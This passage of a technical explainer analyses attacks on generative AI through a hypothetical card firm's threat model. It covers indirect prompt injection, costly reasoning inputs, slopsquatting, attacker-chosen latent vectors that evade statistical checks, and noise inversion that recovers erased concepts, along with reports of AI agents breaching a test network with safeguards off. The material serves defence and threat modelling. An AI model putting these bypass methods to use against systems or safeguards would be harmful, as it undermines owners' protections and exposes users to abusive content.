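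The test left out some of the difficulties a real attacker would face. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. In an earlier test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, AISI considers its result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

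Zero Energy was also a test of breaking into a Windows network, not of finding inputs that fool a model, so it gives only indirect evidence about attacks on shared generators. But an agent that can design experiments and build tools to break into a network could probably run a published attack method on a downloaded model, which is a better-documented task.

But agents make simple attacks cheaper too. In the example, if an agent cuts the cost of the search from $5,000 to $500, the search pays off with 11 victims instead of 103. If agents also cut the cost of a simple attack from $50 to $5, the threshold rises to 126. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks more than it changes attackers' goals, which is consistent with many more simple attacks in the future.

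Agents therefore weaken the objection mainly where simple attacks fail. Until recently, a defender who had blocked the easy attacks could assume that most attackers lacked the skill or money to look for others. Zero Energy had no known way in, but the models found one for a few hundred dollars. Most attacks probably still use simple methods, but that is now a less reliable guide to what an attacker could do to a popular and otherwise well-protected model.

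The risk also depends on who can use such agents without restrictions. OpenAI's public versions have safeguards, but users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did as well on 70 hacking tasks as closed models from four to five months earlier, though they were further behind in simulated networks. Haigh expects open-weight models to be able to break into some organizations on their own during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

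## Threat models: what an attacker wants, knows and controls

Whether a system is secure depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can control. A generator that is safe on an artist's laptop may be dangerous behind a public web page, even with the same weights.

Suppose three people run a greeting card firm. They download an image generator from a model hub, run it on a rented server and make it available through a web page. Visitors type a description of the picture they want, and they can upload a photo for the generator to restyle. They can also paste a link to a page such as a wedding announcement, and a small language model from the same hub reads that page and writes the description. The firm prints the cards and shows recent pictures in a public gallery.

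An asset is anything whose loss, exposure or misuse would hurt the firm or its customers. The firm's assets include the server, its computing budget, its customers' photos and its reputation. They also include an adapter that the firm trained on its illustrator's drawings and that a competitor might want to copy.

A trust boundary is a point where data or code passes from someone the firm has no reason to trust into something it relies on. Whatever crosses the boundary is untrusted input, because an attacker could have written or changed it. The card firm has six trust boundaries:

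| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Who could have written or changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub to server | Weights, configuration files, sample code | The uploader, or someone who took over the uploader's account |
| Package registry to server | Software libraries that the site needs | Anyone who publishes a package |
| Visitor's browser to server | Descriptions, photos, settings such as picture size | Any visitor |
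| Linked web page to language model | The text of the page | The page's owner, or anyone who can comment on it |
| Language model to image generator | The description it wrote | Anyone who influenced the language model |
| Image generator to gallery | Finished pictures | Any visitor whose picture gets in |

The last two are easy to overlook because both ends are on the firm's own server. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends treating a model as an untrusted part of the system and designing the rest so that a bad output does little damage. The card firm could have a person look at each picture before it goes into the gallery.

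New features can add trust boundaries. To save computing time, some image services store earlier work and reuse it when a new description is similar to an earlier one. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that response times showed how many steps such a service had skipped, even when measured from a computer over 600 kilometers away. A visitor might use this to find out whether someone else had asked for a similar picture, so the firm would need a trust boundary between visitors too.

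A threat model also lists whom the firm trusts, such as the company that rents it the server. That company could read everything on the server, and the firm can do little about that except choose carefully.

### What the attacker wants

The edition by Vassilev and colleagues, numbered AI 100-2 E2025, was still NIST's latest in November 2026. It sorts attacks on generative AI by four aims:

- **Integrity:** the attacker makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants. A customer might order a card with a kitten and get one with a hate symbol.
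- **Confidentiality:** the attacker gets restricted information, such as customers' photos or the firm's adapter. NIST calls this a privacy compromise, although it notes that "confidentiality" is the usual word in computer security.
- **Availability:** the attacker keeps other people from using the system when they need it. The page might stop responding in the week before Valentine's Day.
- **Misuse:** the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the owner placed on the system, such as a filter against nude pictures of real people.

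NIST lists misuse only for generative AI. Its taxonomy for predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, has just the first three aims.

The right response depends on the attacker's aim. The firm can take the page offline to stop a leak of customers' photos, but if the attacker wants the page offline, this would give them what they want.

An attacker can often use one method for several aims. Hidden instructions on a linked web page could make the language model write an insulting description, repeat private text or work on a pointless task for minutes. NIST's index separately lists supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a component before the victim gets it. This category describes a method more than an aim, since an attacker could use a tampered model for any of the four aims.

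### What the attacker knows and controls

The card firm uses a public generator, so an attacker who identifies it can download the same weights. The attacker still lacks the firm's adapter and the details of its filter. NIST calls this gray-box knowledge, meaning anything between full and minimal knowledge of the system. NIST's definition of white-box knowledge includes the training data, so even an attacker with all the weights may have only gray-box knowledge.

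Attackers who know little about a system can still learn from what it does. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, mentions some that use only response times to judge which inputs are getting closer to the goal. Hiding a model's internal scores does not prevent these attacks.

NIST distinguishes four kinds of control. Anyone who visits the firm's page has query access, meaning they can send requests. The owner of a linked web page has resource control, because the language model reads that page. People whose pictures ended up in the generator's training set had some control over its training data. The uploader has model control, meaning they can change the weights.

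These kinds of control give an attacker five main entry points:

| Entry point | How an attacker could reach it at the card firm | Section on the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | Use a setting that affects the random numbers | *Latent vectors chosen by an attacker* |
| Image | Upload an altered photo | *Images altered before a generator reads them* |
| Text | Type a description or edit a linked page | *Instructions hidden in text that a language model reads* |
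| Weights | Publish a tampered model on the hub | *Generators with hidden triggers* |
| Configuration file | Publish a model whose settings make the loading software run extra code | *Model files that run an attacker's code* |

### Four degrees of control over the latent vector

Control over the latent vector z is rarely all or nothing. Rawat and colleagues distinguish four degrees.

With full control, the attacker sets every number in z. Visitors would have this if the generator ran in their browsers.

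With partial control, the attacker sets only some of the numbers in z. The page might have two sliders, for background color and drawing style, each tied to one number. If z has 512 numbers, the attacker chooses two, and the server draws the other 510 at random.

In the third case, the attacker knows or controls the random seed from which the software computes z. Many image tools let users enter a seed so that they can get the same picture again. The attacker can't produce any z they like this way, but they can try many seeds on their own copy of the model and use the best one. If the software accepts 32-bit seeds, there are about 4.3 billion to choose from. At one picture per second, one machine could try a million seeds in less than 12 days but would need about 136 years to try them all.

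An attacker may know the seed even if the page has no seed setting. Rawat and colleagues point out that someone who publishes a tampered model can include sample code that fixes the seed. StyleGAN's sample code also fixes the seed, presumably so that users can reproduce its pictures. If the card firm copies such code, the attacker knows in advance which latent vectors the server will use and can tamper with the model so that one of them produces a picture of the attacker's choice.

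An attacker with no control knows only that the firm uses the tampered model. Rawat and colleagues argue that such an attacker can still do harm. If customers learn that the generator can produce illegal pictures, the firm might have to shut it down and check all its past output. This is plausible for a large company with a legal department. But a strict rule against generators that can produce illegal pictures could also exclude many untampered ones, because training does not constrain what they produce for latent vectors far outside the prior.

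### Trusted and untrusted models and inputs

The attacks fall into a grid according to whether the victim can trust the model and whether the victim can trust the input. Nobody has tampered with a trusted model, though it may still have flaws. A trusted input comes from someone who means no harm, such as a member of the firm's own staff.

| | Trusted input | Untrusted input |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted model** | Ordinary failures; invented package names that an attacker registers | Chosen latent vectors; altered images; instructions hidden in text; jailbreaks; costly inputs; queries that extract private data |
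| **Untrusted model** | Files that run code when the software loads them; triggers that the victim sets off unknowingly | Triggers that the attacker sends; every attack that also works on a trusted model |

The card firm starts in the bottom right cell because it uses a stranger's model and accepts inputs from the public. It could move up by downloading the model from the original developer and comparing the file's hash, a digital fingerprint, with the one the developer published. If the hashes match, the file is the one the developer released, but the developer could still be dishonest. The firm could move left by replacing free text, photos and links with a menu of 50 descriptions written by its staff. That would block most hostile inputs, but visitors might not find the page worth using.

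If the firm published its adapter, anyone could download it and search it on their own machine for traces of customers' photos. Filters on the firm's server couldn't stop this attack on privacy, because the queries would never reach the server.

### Telling attacks from their neighbors

An attack needs someone who causes or exploits a failure on purpose. NIST excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. The output alone is often not enough to tell whether a failure was an attack. If a customer asks a model for a kitten and gets something obscene, the cause may be chance or a hidden trigger planted by an attacker.

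Whether an attacker can control the seed affects how often the failure occurs. Suppose one picture in 100,000 is obscene by chance. A firm that generates 1,000 pictures a day would see one about every 100 days and might reasonably accept that. But if visitors can set the seed, someone who finds a seed that produces such a picture can get it on every request.

It also matters whether the attacker is the user or a third party. A visitor who persuades the language model to break its rules, as in a jailbreak, is carrying out what NIST calls a direct prompting attack. If the owner of a linked page hides instructions in its text, that is indirect prompt injection. The visitor who pastes the link has done nothing wrong and is often the victim. The firm can respond to a jailbreak by blocking the visitor's account, but after an injection this would punish the wrong person. Some writers use "prompt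 injection" for both attacks.

Attackers can act during training or use. In poisoning, they change the training data or the weights before the firm uses the model. In evasion, they send a harmful input to an unchanged model. The firm can fix an evasion problem by filtering inputs, but it has to repair or replace a poisoned model. Harm from poisoning can also appear months after the attack, so recent server logs may not show who did it.

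For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors, which rely on hidden triggers, as the only attacks that need control over both training and later inputs. An attacker who targets a generator might not need to control later inputs, because the victim's own software can supply the trigger, as it does when it runs the sample code with a fixed seed.

### An offensive picture that only one person sees

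A man gets the firm's generator to draw an obscene caricature, looks at it and closes the page. If he got around a filter to make the picture, this fits NIST's definition of misuse. If the firm has no filter, the generator produced what he requested and there was no attack. If the firm bans such pictures only in its terms of service, he broke a rule but did not get around a technical restriction.

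Sun and colleagues, by contrast, say an attacker breaks a model by making it produce samples outside its intended domain, regardless of who sees them. By that definition, making a generator meant for children's cards produce an obscene picture would be a successful attack even if the firm had no filter.

The firm lost a few seconds of computing time, and its filter, if it has one, turned out to be weak. The harm grows if the picture shows a real person or crosses another boundary, for instance into the gallery or onto a printed card with the firm's name. The firm cannot see what the man does with the file, so it has good reason to treat a bypassed filter as misuse even when nobody else seems to have seen the result.

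Suppose he instead sends someone a link that fills in the description and the seed. The recipient opens it expecting a birthday card and sees the caricature. That makes it an attack on integrity with a clear victim, even though the generator did the same computation.

### Inputs that are costly to process

Some inputs make a model do far more work than usual. Gu and colleagues contrast these inputs with ordinary flooding, in which an attacker sends huge numbers of requests. A single request of normal size can require heavy computation, so a limit on requests per minute may not help. The idea predates today's language models. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports that in 2021, researchers created "sponge examples" that raised the energy use and response time of translation services up to 6,000-fold.

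Language models that reason before they answer are natural targets because the input affects how long they reason. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that lead to very long reasoning. Measuring the length of each response would have increasingly slowed training as the prompts improved, so they used a small network that predicts the length from the target model's hidden states in about 0.2 milliseconds.

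Across seven open and three commercial models, the responses averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary prompts. Liu and colleagues also simulated a server on which 10% of requests were hostile and no response could exceed 32,000 tokens. The hostile requests took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server handled about half as many normal requests as before.

These figures imply that each hostile request took about 16 times as much computing time as a normal one. If computing time had scaled with the average number of tokens, the ratio would have been 6.5 and the hostile share about 42%. Normal responses may have been shorter in the simulation, and tokens late in a long response also take more computing time. The effect could be much smaller in a real service with a different mix of requests.

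Other evidence suggests that such attacks are harder in practice. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that most attacks meant to lengthen a model's output work poorly in production systems. It instead targets the software that schedules requests. Gu and colleagues add that a slow request causes an outage only under certain conditions, such as when the server has little spare capacity and no time limit.

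The card firm's image generator is fairly safe from this because diffusion models usually run a fixed number of steps, such as 30, whatever the description. But if visitors can choose the number of steps, a request for 300 takes about ten times as long. Gu and colleagues would class that as an oversized request rather than a hidden increase in work, but the firm still needs to cap the number of steps.

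The language model is more exposed. If it normally needs 100 tokens to write a description, a response of 18,759 tokens would use nearly 190 times the normal amount. The firm could stop the model after 500 tokens, which would rarely affect an honest visitor. Gu and colleagues stress that a limit must apply to the model's work and not only to the result. Shortening the finished description to 500 characters would not help if the model had already used thousands of tokens on reasoning. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests a similar cutoff for any request that uses too much time or energy.

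If the firm's server rents extra capacity automatically, the page may stay fast for everyone while the bill grows. No user loses access, so the attack does not quite count as a loss of availability under NIST's definition. The firm can still cover it in its threat model by listing the computing budget as an asset.

### Invented package names

The card firm's programmer asks a coding model for a way to resize photos. The model suggests installing a package, which is ready-made software from a public registry, but it has made up the package's name. Normally the installation would fail, but if an attacker has already registered that name, the programmer installs the attacker's code. Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

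In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) assume only that the attacker can use the same models as the victims, collect package names that the models invent, and register them. The attacker does not alter the model or send any input to the victim's copy. They tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript tasks, which produced 576,000 code samples. Of the 2.23 million package names in those samples, 19.7% did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

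Many of these mistakes were repeatable, which makes them more useful to an attacker than random ones would be. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to invented names and ran each another ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. However, 81% of the names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

Newer models invent package names less often, at least compared with the older open ones. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. For each model, including the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned did not exist. The comparison with the earlier study is imperfect because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to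 list the packages its code needed.

All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that a similar search for names would cost about $1,160.

Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, including small versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. Letting the models look up relevant information before they answered reduced the rate to 11.5%. A firm that runs a small coding model on its own machine to protect its data may therefore face more invented package names than one that rents a leading model.

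Attackers have been slow to use this opportunity. Churilov's list of shared names was public by accident for about six months in 2026. In that time, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect of publication. At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

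Suppose a programmer follows 200 package suggestions a year, 4% of which name packages that do not exist, and someone has registered 1% of those names. The programmer would install a registered package about once in 12 years, and that package might be harmless. Among 10,000 such programmers, there would be about 800 such installs a year. Attackers would tend to register the names that models invent most often, which could make the number higher.

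In NIST's terms, the invented package name is an inaccuracy, not an attack. The attack begins when someone registers the name to exploit it, and it reaches the card firm by crossing the boundary between the package registry and the server. Filters on the model's inputs can't stop it because the programmer's question is harmless.

Checking that a package exists does not solve the problem either, because the attack depends on the package existing. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models invented already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python. The firm could instead keep a list of approved packages and have someone check a new package's age, publisher and source code before adding it.

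## Latent vectors chosen by an attacker

If the card firm's image generator ran in visitors' browsers, a visitor could replace the random latent vector with one of their own. Pasquini and colleagues found latent vectors that made a generator of celebrity faces produce handwritten digits, without any change to its weights or software. Sun and colleagues credit them with the first such attack on a GAN generator.

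### The web-service scenario

Pasquini and colleagues imagine a website where visitors make pictures with a GAN, then save and share them. The attacker has the GAN's weights, either because the site runs the generator on visitors' devices or because it uses a public model. The attacker searches for a latent vector that produces, for example, a pornographic picture, and submits that vector to the site. The site then shows the picture as its own.

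The researchers compare this to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted website to deliver the attacker's code to other people. In the reflected form, the code travels in a link that the victim clicks. In the stored form, the site saves the code and sends it to everyone who opens the page. An attacker could likewise put a latent vector in a link, from which the page rebuilds a picture, or in a saved gallery entry. A picture does not run code, so it can't steal a visitor's password, but it can harm the people who see it and the site's reputation.

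The attack is useful only if the site accepts a latent vector z, and the server or another visitor's browser computes the picture from it and treats the result as the generator's output. If the attacker's browser generates the picture and uploads the finished file, the attacker can upload any picture without searching for a latent vector.

Pasquini and colleagues assume that a careful site owner runs a statistical test on the latent vector z before generating the picture. The test computes a p-value, the probability that a genuine draw from the prior would look at least as unusual as z. If the p-value is below 0.05, the site rejects z.

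### What counts as an out-domain example

An out-domain example is an output x̂ = G(ẑ) that is far from what the owner expects, even though the latent vector ẑ looks ordinary. More precisely, the probability that x̂ belongs to the kind of data the generator learned to imitate must be negligible, and so must the probability that ẑ is not a valid latent vector.

A distorted face from a face generator would not qualify, because it is still roughly the kind of picture the generator is meant to produce. A strange picture from a vector with values in the thousands would not qualify either, because even a crude check would reject that vector. The definition does not specify how small "negligible" is. In the experiments, the researchers met the first condition by choosing target pictures from unrelated collections, and used the statistical test to check the second.

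### The search for a latent vector

The attacker first picks a target picture, then looks for the latent vector whose output comes closest to it. This is called latent search or generator inversion. It minimizes

L(z) = d(target, G(z)) + ρ(z)

where d measures how much the output differs from the target. In the reported results, d is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

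The penalty ρ keeps the vector ordinary by matching its moments to those of the prior. The i-th moment of a vector is the average of its numbers after raising each to the power i. For a standard normal prior, the first four should be close to 0, 1, 0 and 3. For a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the first six should be close to 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, 0 and 1/7. The penalty is

ρ(z) = Σ ωᵢ (μᵢ − mᵢ(z))²

where μᵢ is the prior's i-th moment, mᵢ(z) is the vector's, and ωᵢ sets how much that moment counts. Pasquini and colleagues used four moments for the normal prior and six for the uniform one. An earlier inversion method had penalized only differences in the mean and standard deviation.

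The search starts from a random z and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces L. Each step is z ← z − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient and η is the step size. Pasquini and colleagues print a plus sign in this formula, but they describe gradient descent, which needs a minus.

For example, suppose a generator has one latent number and one pixel, with G(z) = 2z, a target of 1 and no penalty. At z = 0, the squared error is 1 and its gradient is −4. With η = 0.1, subtracting η times the gradient moves z to 0.4 and lowers the error to 0.04, while adding it moves z to −0.4 and raises the error to 3.24.

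### The experiments

The researchers attacked DCGAN, a standard early GAN design for images, and ACGAN, a conditional GAN that also takes a class label. They trained each generator on one of three collections of 32-by-32-pixel images: CIFAR10 (photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ColorMNIST (handwritten digits on randomly colored backgrounds).

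The 128 targets came in equal numbers from four other collections, one each of handwritten characters, celebrity faces, shoes and various photographs. The researchers took the various photographs from classes that do not occur in CIFAR10. They tried three statistical tests, which all led to the same decisions, and chose the Anderson-Darling test because it gives more weight to extreme values.

Between 99% and 100% of the vectors passed, whatever the design, training images or prior. The table gives the average error with the normal prior.

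| Generator | 100 latent numbers | 256 | 512 | 512, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CIFAR10 | 0.0106 | 0.0051 | 0.0037 | 0.0027 |
| DCGAN, SVHN | 0.0186 | 0.0114 | 0.0095 | 0.0053 |
| DCGAN, ColorMNIST | 0.0631 | 0.0529 | 0.0437 | 0.0259 |
| ACGAN, CIFAR10 | 0.0235 | 0.0131 | 0.0091 | – |
| ACGAN, SVHN | 0.0267 | 0.0169 | 0.0163 | – |

For the CIFAR10 DCGAN, the fall from 0.0106 to 0.0037 means a typical pixel was off by about 6% of the brightness range instead of 10%. A longer latent vector gives the attacker more numbers to adjust, so it can carry more detail about the target. The last column shows how much further the copies were from their targets because of the penalty used to pass the test.

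In the ACGAN experiments, the defender picked the class at random and the attacker could change only the latent vector z. This made the copies less accurate, but the attack still worked for every class. For example, even if the defender picks "ship", the attacker can find a vector that makes the generator draw a shoe.

### Why the test on the vector is weak

The test checks whether the 512 numbers in the latent vector, taken together, look like 512 draws from a normal distribution, regardless of their order. But their order affects the picture, because the generator applies different weights to each position in the vector.

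Every rearrangement of a passing vector therefore passes too. A vector of 100 different numbers has about 10^158 rearrangements, and they can all produce different pictures. A genuine draw would almost never be sorted from smallest to largest, yet sorting a vector leaves its p-value unchanged.

The penalty is similarly loose because fixing four moments of a 512-number vector puts only four conditions on 512 unknowns, which leaves the attacker 508 directions to move in. That may explain why the penalty reduces accuracy so little.

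The pass rate is itself a little suspicious, because a test at the 0.05 level is designed to reject 5% of vectors drawn at random from the prior, and the attacker's vectors were rejected less often. An owner could also reject vectors that fit the prior too well. An attacker could respond by matching the moments of a random draw instead of the prior's ideal values, as Sun and colleagues' penalty does.

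One better test is to examine a vector's power spectrum, which shows how much of its variation comes from slow or fast oscillations along the list. In randomly drawn noise the variation is spread roughly evenly, while in a sorted vector nearly all of it is slow. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) use the power spectrum in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* to help people adjust the noise to get more attractive pictures. They found that penalties on moments alone could leave patterns in the noise that led to unrealistic pictures.

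Hwang and colleagues shuffle the vector before they compute the spectrum. A defender should skip this step, because shuffling makes a sorted vector look like random noise again. Even a spectrum test on the original order would not stop a determined attacker for long. The spectrum is differentiable, so the attacker can add the spectrum test to ρ and satisfy both tests.

### Keeping the worst of many honest draws

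Even a perfect test for vectors that did not come from the prior would not stop an attacker. Like someone who can set the seed, the attacker could try many random draws from the prior on a private copy of the generator and keep the one that produces the worst picture. If one picture in 100,000 is obscene by chance, finding one takes about 28 hours on average at one picture per second. Because the vector is a genuine draw, a test that ignores the generator's output has no basis for rejecting it. The attacker can also run the test in advance and discard any vector that fails.

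People already select latent vectors for harmless reasons. *IS-Diff* (2025), a paper on filling in missing parts of images, describes methods that try several starting noises and keep the one that scores best on a quality measure. An attacker could use the same methods by changing only the measure.

A perfect test would still help, because the attacker could no longer get whatever picture they like. A face generator might produce a disturbing face once in 100,000 random draws, but it would almost never produce a particular photograph of a shoe. The owner would still have to deal with the worst pictures the generator makes from random draws.

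### Where the attack fails

The search failed to reproduce the targets on the ColorMNIST generators, although the vectors passed the test. With 512 latent numbers, a typical pixel was still off by about 21% of the brightness range. Pasquini and colleagues attribute this failure to the training images. They estimated how varied each collection was and found that error was lower for the more varied ones. A generator trained only on digits on plain backgrounds may lack the shapes and textures needed to draw a face. A narrow generator may therefore be safer than one that can draw many things, though it is also less useful.

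Variety does not fully explain which GANs are vulnerable. In further experiments, some GANs built with ResNet, a network design with connections that skip layers, resisted the attack even after training on CIFAR10. The researchers suspect that the design is responsible but don't establish why. If they are right, developers might be able to build generators that resist the attack without limiting what they learn.

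Pasquini and colleagues also did not test one obvious defense, which is for the owner to check the model's output. A site that generates faces could run a face detector on every picture and refuse to display any without a face. This seems more promising than testing z, since an out-domain example is by definition far from what the owner expects. But an attacker who also has a copy of the detector could add its score to L and search for a picture that fools it. A hidden detector or a human reviewer would be harder to fool.

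### Arbitrary pictures from a face generator

In the same year, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, tried to reproduce 25 pictures, including faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings, with a StyleGAN trained on human faces. They wanted to edit photographs, not to attack anyone. The copies were recognizable.

Abdal and colleagues could not do this through the ordinary latent vector, z. StyleGAN turns the 512 numbers of z into another 512 numbers, w, and feeds w to each of its 18 layers. Searching for a good z or w did not give reasonable results. They succeeded only when they gave each layer its own w, for a total of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.

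The error combines pixel differences with differences in visual features. In units of 100,000, and using the better of two starting points, it was 0.31 for faces, 0.74 for cats, 0.85 for dogs, 1.27 for cars and 3.45 for paintings. Moving a face 140 pixels to the right raised the error to 0.78, about the same as for a cat.

When the researchers blended two non-face pictures, outlines of human faces appeared in between. They suggest that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later layers cover it. This would explain how a generator can produce pictures from outside its domain. It can produce a picture of a car without having learned what cars look like if its later layers can put colors and edges almost anywhere.

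These pictures do not meet Pasquini and colleagues' second condition. The 18 vectors would normally be identical, so a site could reject any request in which they differ. They also ended up at a distance of 71 to 105 from the average face, compared with 31 for the vectors for real faces. The result is good evidence of what the layers can generate, but weak evidence that an attacker who controls only z could make StyleGAN generate it.

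Part of the difference is probably due to size. The next table compares how many values the attacker can set with how many make up the picture.

| Generator | Numbers the attacker sets | Numbers in the picture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, shortest vector | 100 | 3,072 | 1 to 31 |
| DCGAN, longest vector | 512 | 3,072 | 1 to 6 |
| StyleGAN, z or w | 512 | 3,145,728 | 1 to 6,144 |
| StyleGAN, a separate w for each layer | 9,216 | 3,145,728 | 1 to 341 |
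| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 16,384 | 786,432 | 1 to 48 |

The ratio is only a rough guide, since ColorMNIST generators failed at 1 to 6, but it suggests that an attacker has more scope with a diffusion model than with a large GAN.

### Latent vectors changed in transit

The encoder and decoder of an autoencoder can run on different machines. A camera might compress a picture into a latent vector and send it by radio to a receiver, which decodes it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) studies an attacker who changes the vector during transmission.

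Lu and Chen's attacker starts from a real vector z₀ and may move it by at most a distance ε. The attacker tries either to make the decoded picture as different from the original as possible (an untargeted attack) or to make the decoder produce a particular picture (a targeted attack). Lu and Chen tested three kinds of VAE on digits, clothing and celebrity faces, with latent vectors of 10, 30 and 128 numbers.

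The untargeted attack spoiled the pictures more as ε grew. In the targeted attack on digits, the decoder produced an almost entirely black picture at ε = 1. A random vector of ten numbers from a standard normal prior has a typical length of about 3.2, so a change of that size is substantial. Lu and Chen expect other targets to work too but show no results for them. Their experiments are therefore weaker evidence than those of Pasquini and colleagues that an attacker can choose the picture.

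Lu and Chen assume that the attacker can see what the decoder produces for any vector but need not know the decoder's structure. However, their search uses gradients. An attacker without the weights could estimate the gradient by changing one latent number at a time, as in some privacy attacks that Sun and colleagues review. With ten latent numbers, a ten-step search would take 110 queries, or 11 per step. With the 16,384 latent numbers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same search would take more than 160,000 queries, which a website would probably notice.

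Training the decoder on attacked vectors helped against attacks of similar strength, but against much stronger attacks, the retrained model did worse than the original on one of two measures of picture quality. A communication system can use a simpler defense that does not depend on the model. The sender attaches a cryptographic code computed with a secret key, and the receiver discards any vector whose code does not match.

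### Chosen starting noise in diffusion models

In a diffusion model, the attacker chooses the starting noise. They often do not need a long search to find it, because they can run DDIM in reverse from the picture they want and give the resulting noise to the model.

The best evidence comes from research on concept erasure, which developers use to adjust a trained model so that it no longer produces certain things, such as nudity or a living artist's style. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) examined nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six concepts, including nudity, churches and the style of Van Gogh. They started with images of each erased concept, used the weights of the model after erasure to compute the starting noise for each image, and ran the model forward from that noise.

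The models reproduced the pictures closely. The researchers' threshold for good quality was a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels, or a mean squared error of about 0.003. That threshold is slightly better than the best average with the penalty in the GAN experiments, although Stable Diffusion's pictures have 256 times as many pixels.

Most erasure methods break the link between words and pictures. After a developer erases "church", the prompt no longer produces a church, but the network can still turn different starting noises into many different pictures. Blocking the starting noises known to produce an erased concept would not help much, because Rusanovsky and colleagues found at least ten clearly different ones for each of the five pictures they tested per concept.

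They also checked whether the noise was unusual by computing its likelihood under the standard normal prior. That likelihood depends only on the vector's length, so this check is even cruder than the Anderson-Darling test. The noise for pictures of erased concepts was often about as likely as the noise they computed from ordinary photographs. But noise computed from a photograph differs slightly from random noise. For 16,384 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the negative log-likelihood averages about 23,248, with a standard deviation of about 91. The noise for one church picture scored about 23,050, roughly two standard deviations below the average. An owner who set a strict limit on length might reject it, but would then probably also reject noise from people editing ordinary photographs.

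It is less clear that the models retain the erased concepts. The researchers cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them and computed the noise for the result. The model reproduced even the shuffled picture to some extent, although with much lower quality (15 decibels) and from much less likely noise. Some of the success must therefore come from the model's ability to copy whatever picture the noise encodes. This matters to anyone who wants to know what a model has learned, but less to a gallery owner, who ends up with the unwanted picture either way.

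The attacker does not always need the exact weights. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao et al., 2025) erased ten everyday concepts, such as airplanes and cats, with three methods, then computed the noise on either the erased model or the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download. The table shows how often a detector found the erased object in the output. All columns except the first use an empty prompt.

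| Erasure method | Prompt names the object | Noise from the erased model | Noise from the original model | Noise from the erased model, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 92.9% | 57.3% | 35.1% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 54.4% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% | 42.2% |

Receler was the most resistant to prompts, including specially designed ones, but did little against chosen noise. Weng and colleagues developed the defense in the last column. At one step during generation, it finds the parts of the picture that the model associates with the erased object and replaces them with fresh random noise. This takes away some of the attacker's control over z, but the owner has to know which objects to look for, and the erased object still appeared in at least a third of the pictures.

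Many people now routinely search for starting noise that improves pictures. *InpaintSLat* (2026), a method for filling in missing parts of three-dimensional objects, uses a penalty much like the one in the GAN attack, based on the mean, standard deviation and two higher moments. Without the penalty, the newly generated part became more distorted the longer the search ran. An attacker who wants only to copy a finished picture may not need the penalty, but one who wants the model to invent part of the picture has a reason to keep the noise ordinary, even if nobody checks the noise. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) uses chosen noise to help determine whether a picture was in the training data.

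### How far the threat applies in 2026

The usual objection is that attackers can't access the latent vector. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks through the starting noise have little practical value because an attacker has no access to the noise of a model on a victim's machine. The paper is about planted triggers, but the objection applies equally to untampered models. It is correct for privately run models and for the typical online service.

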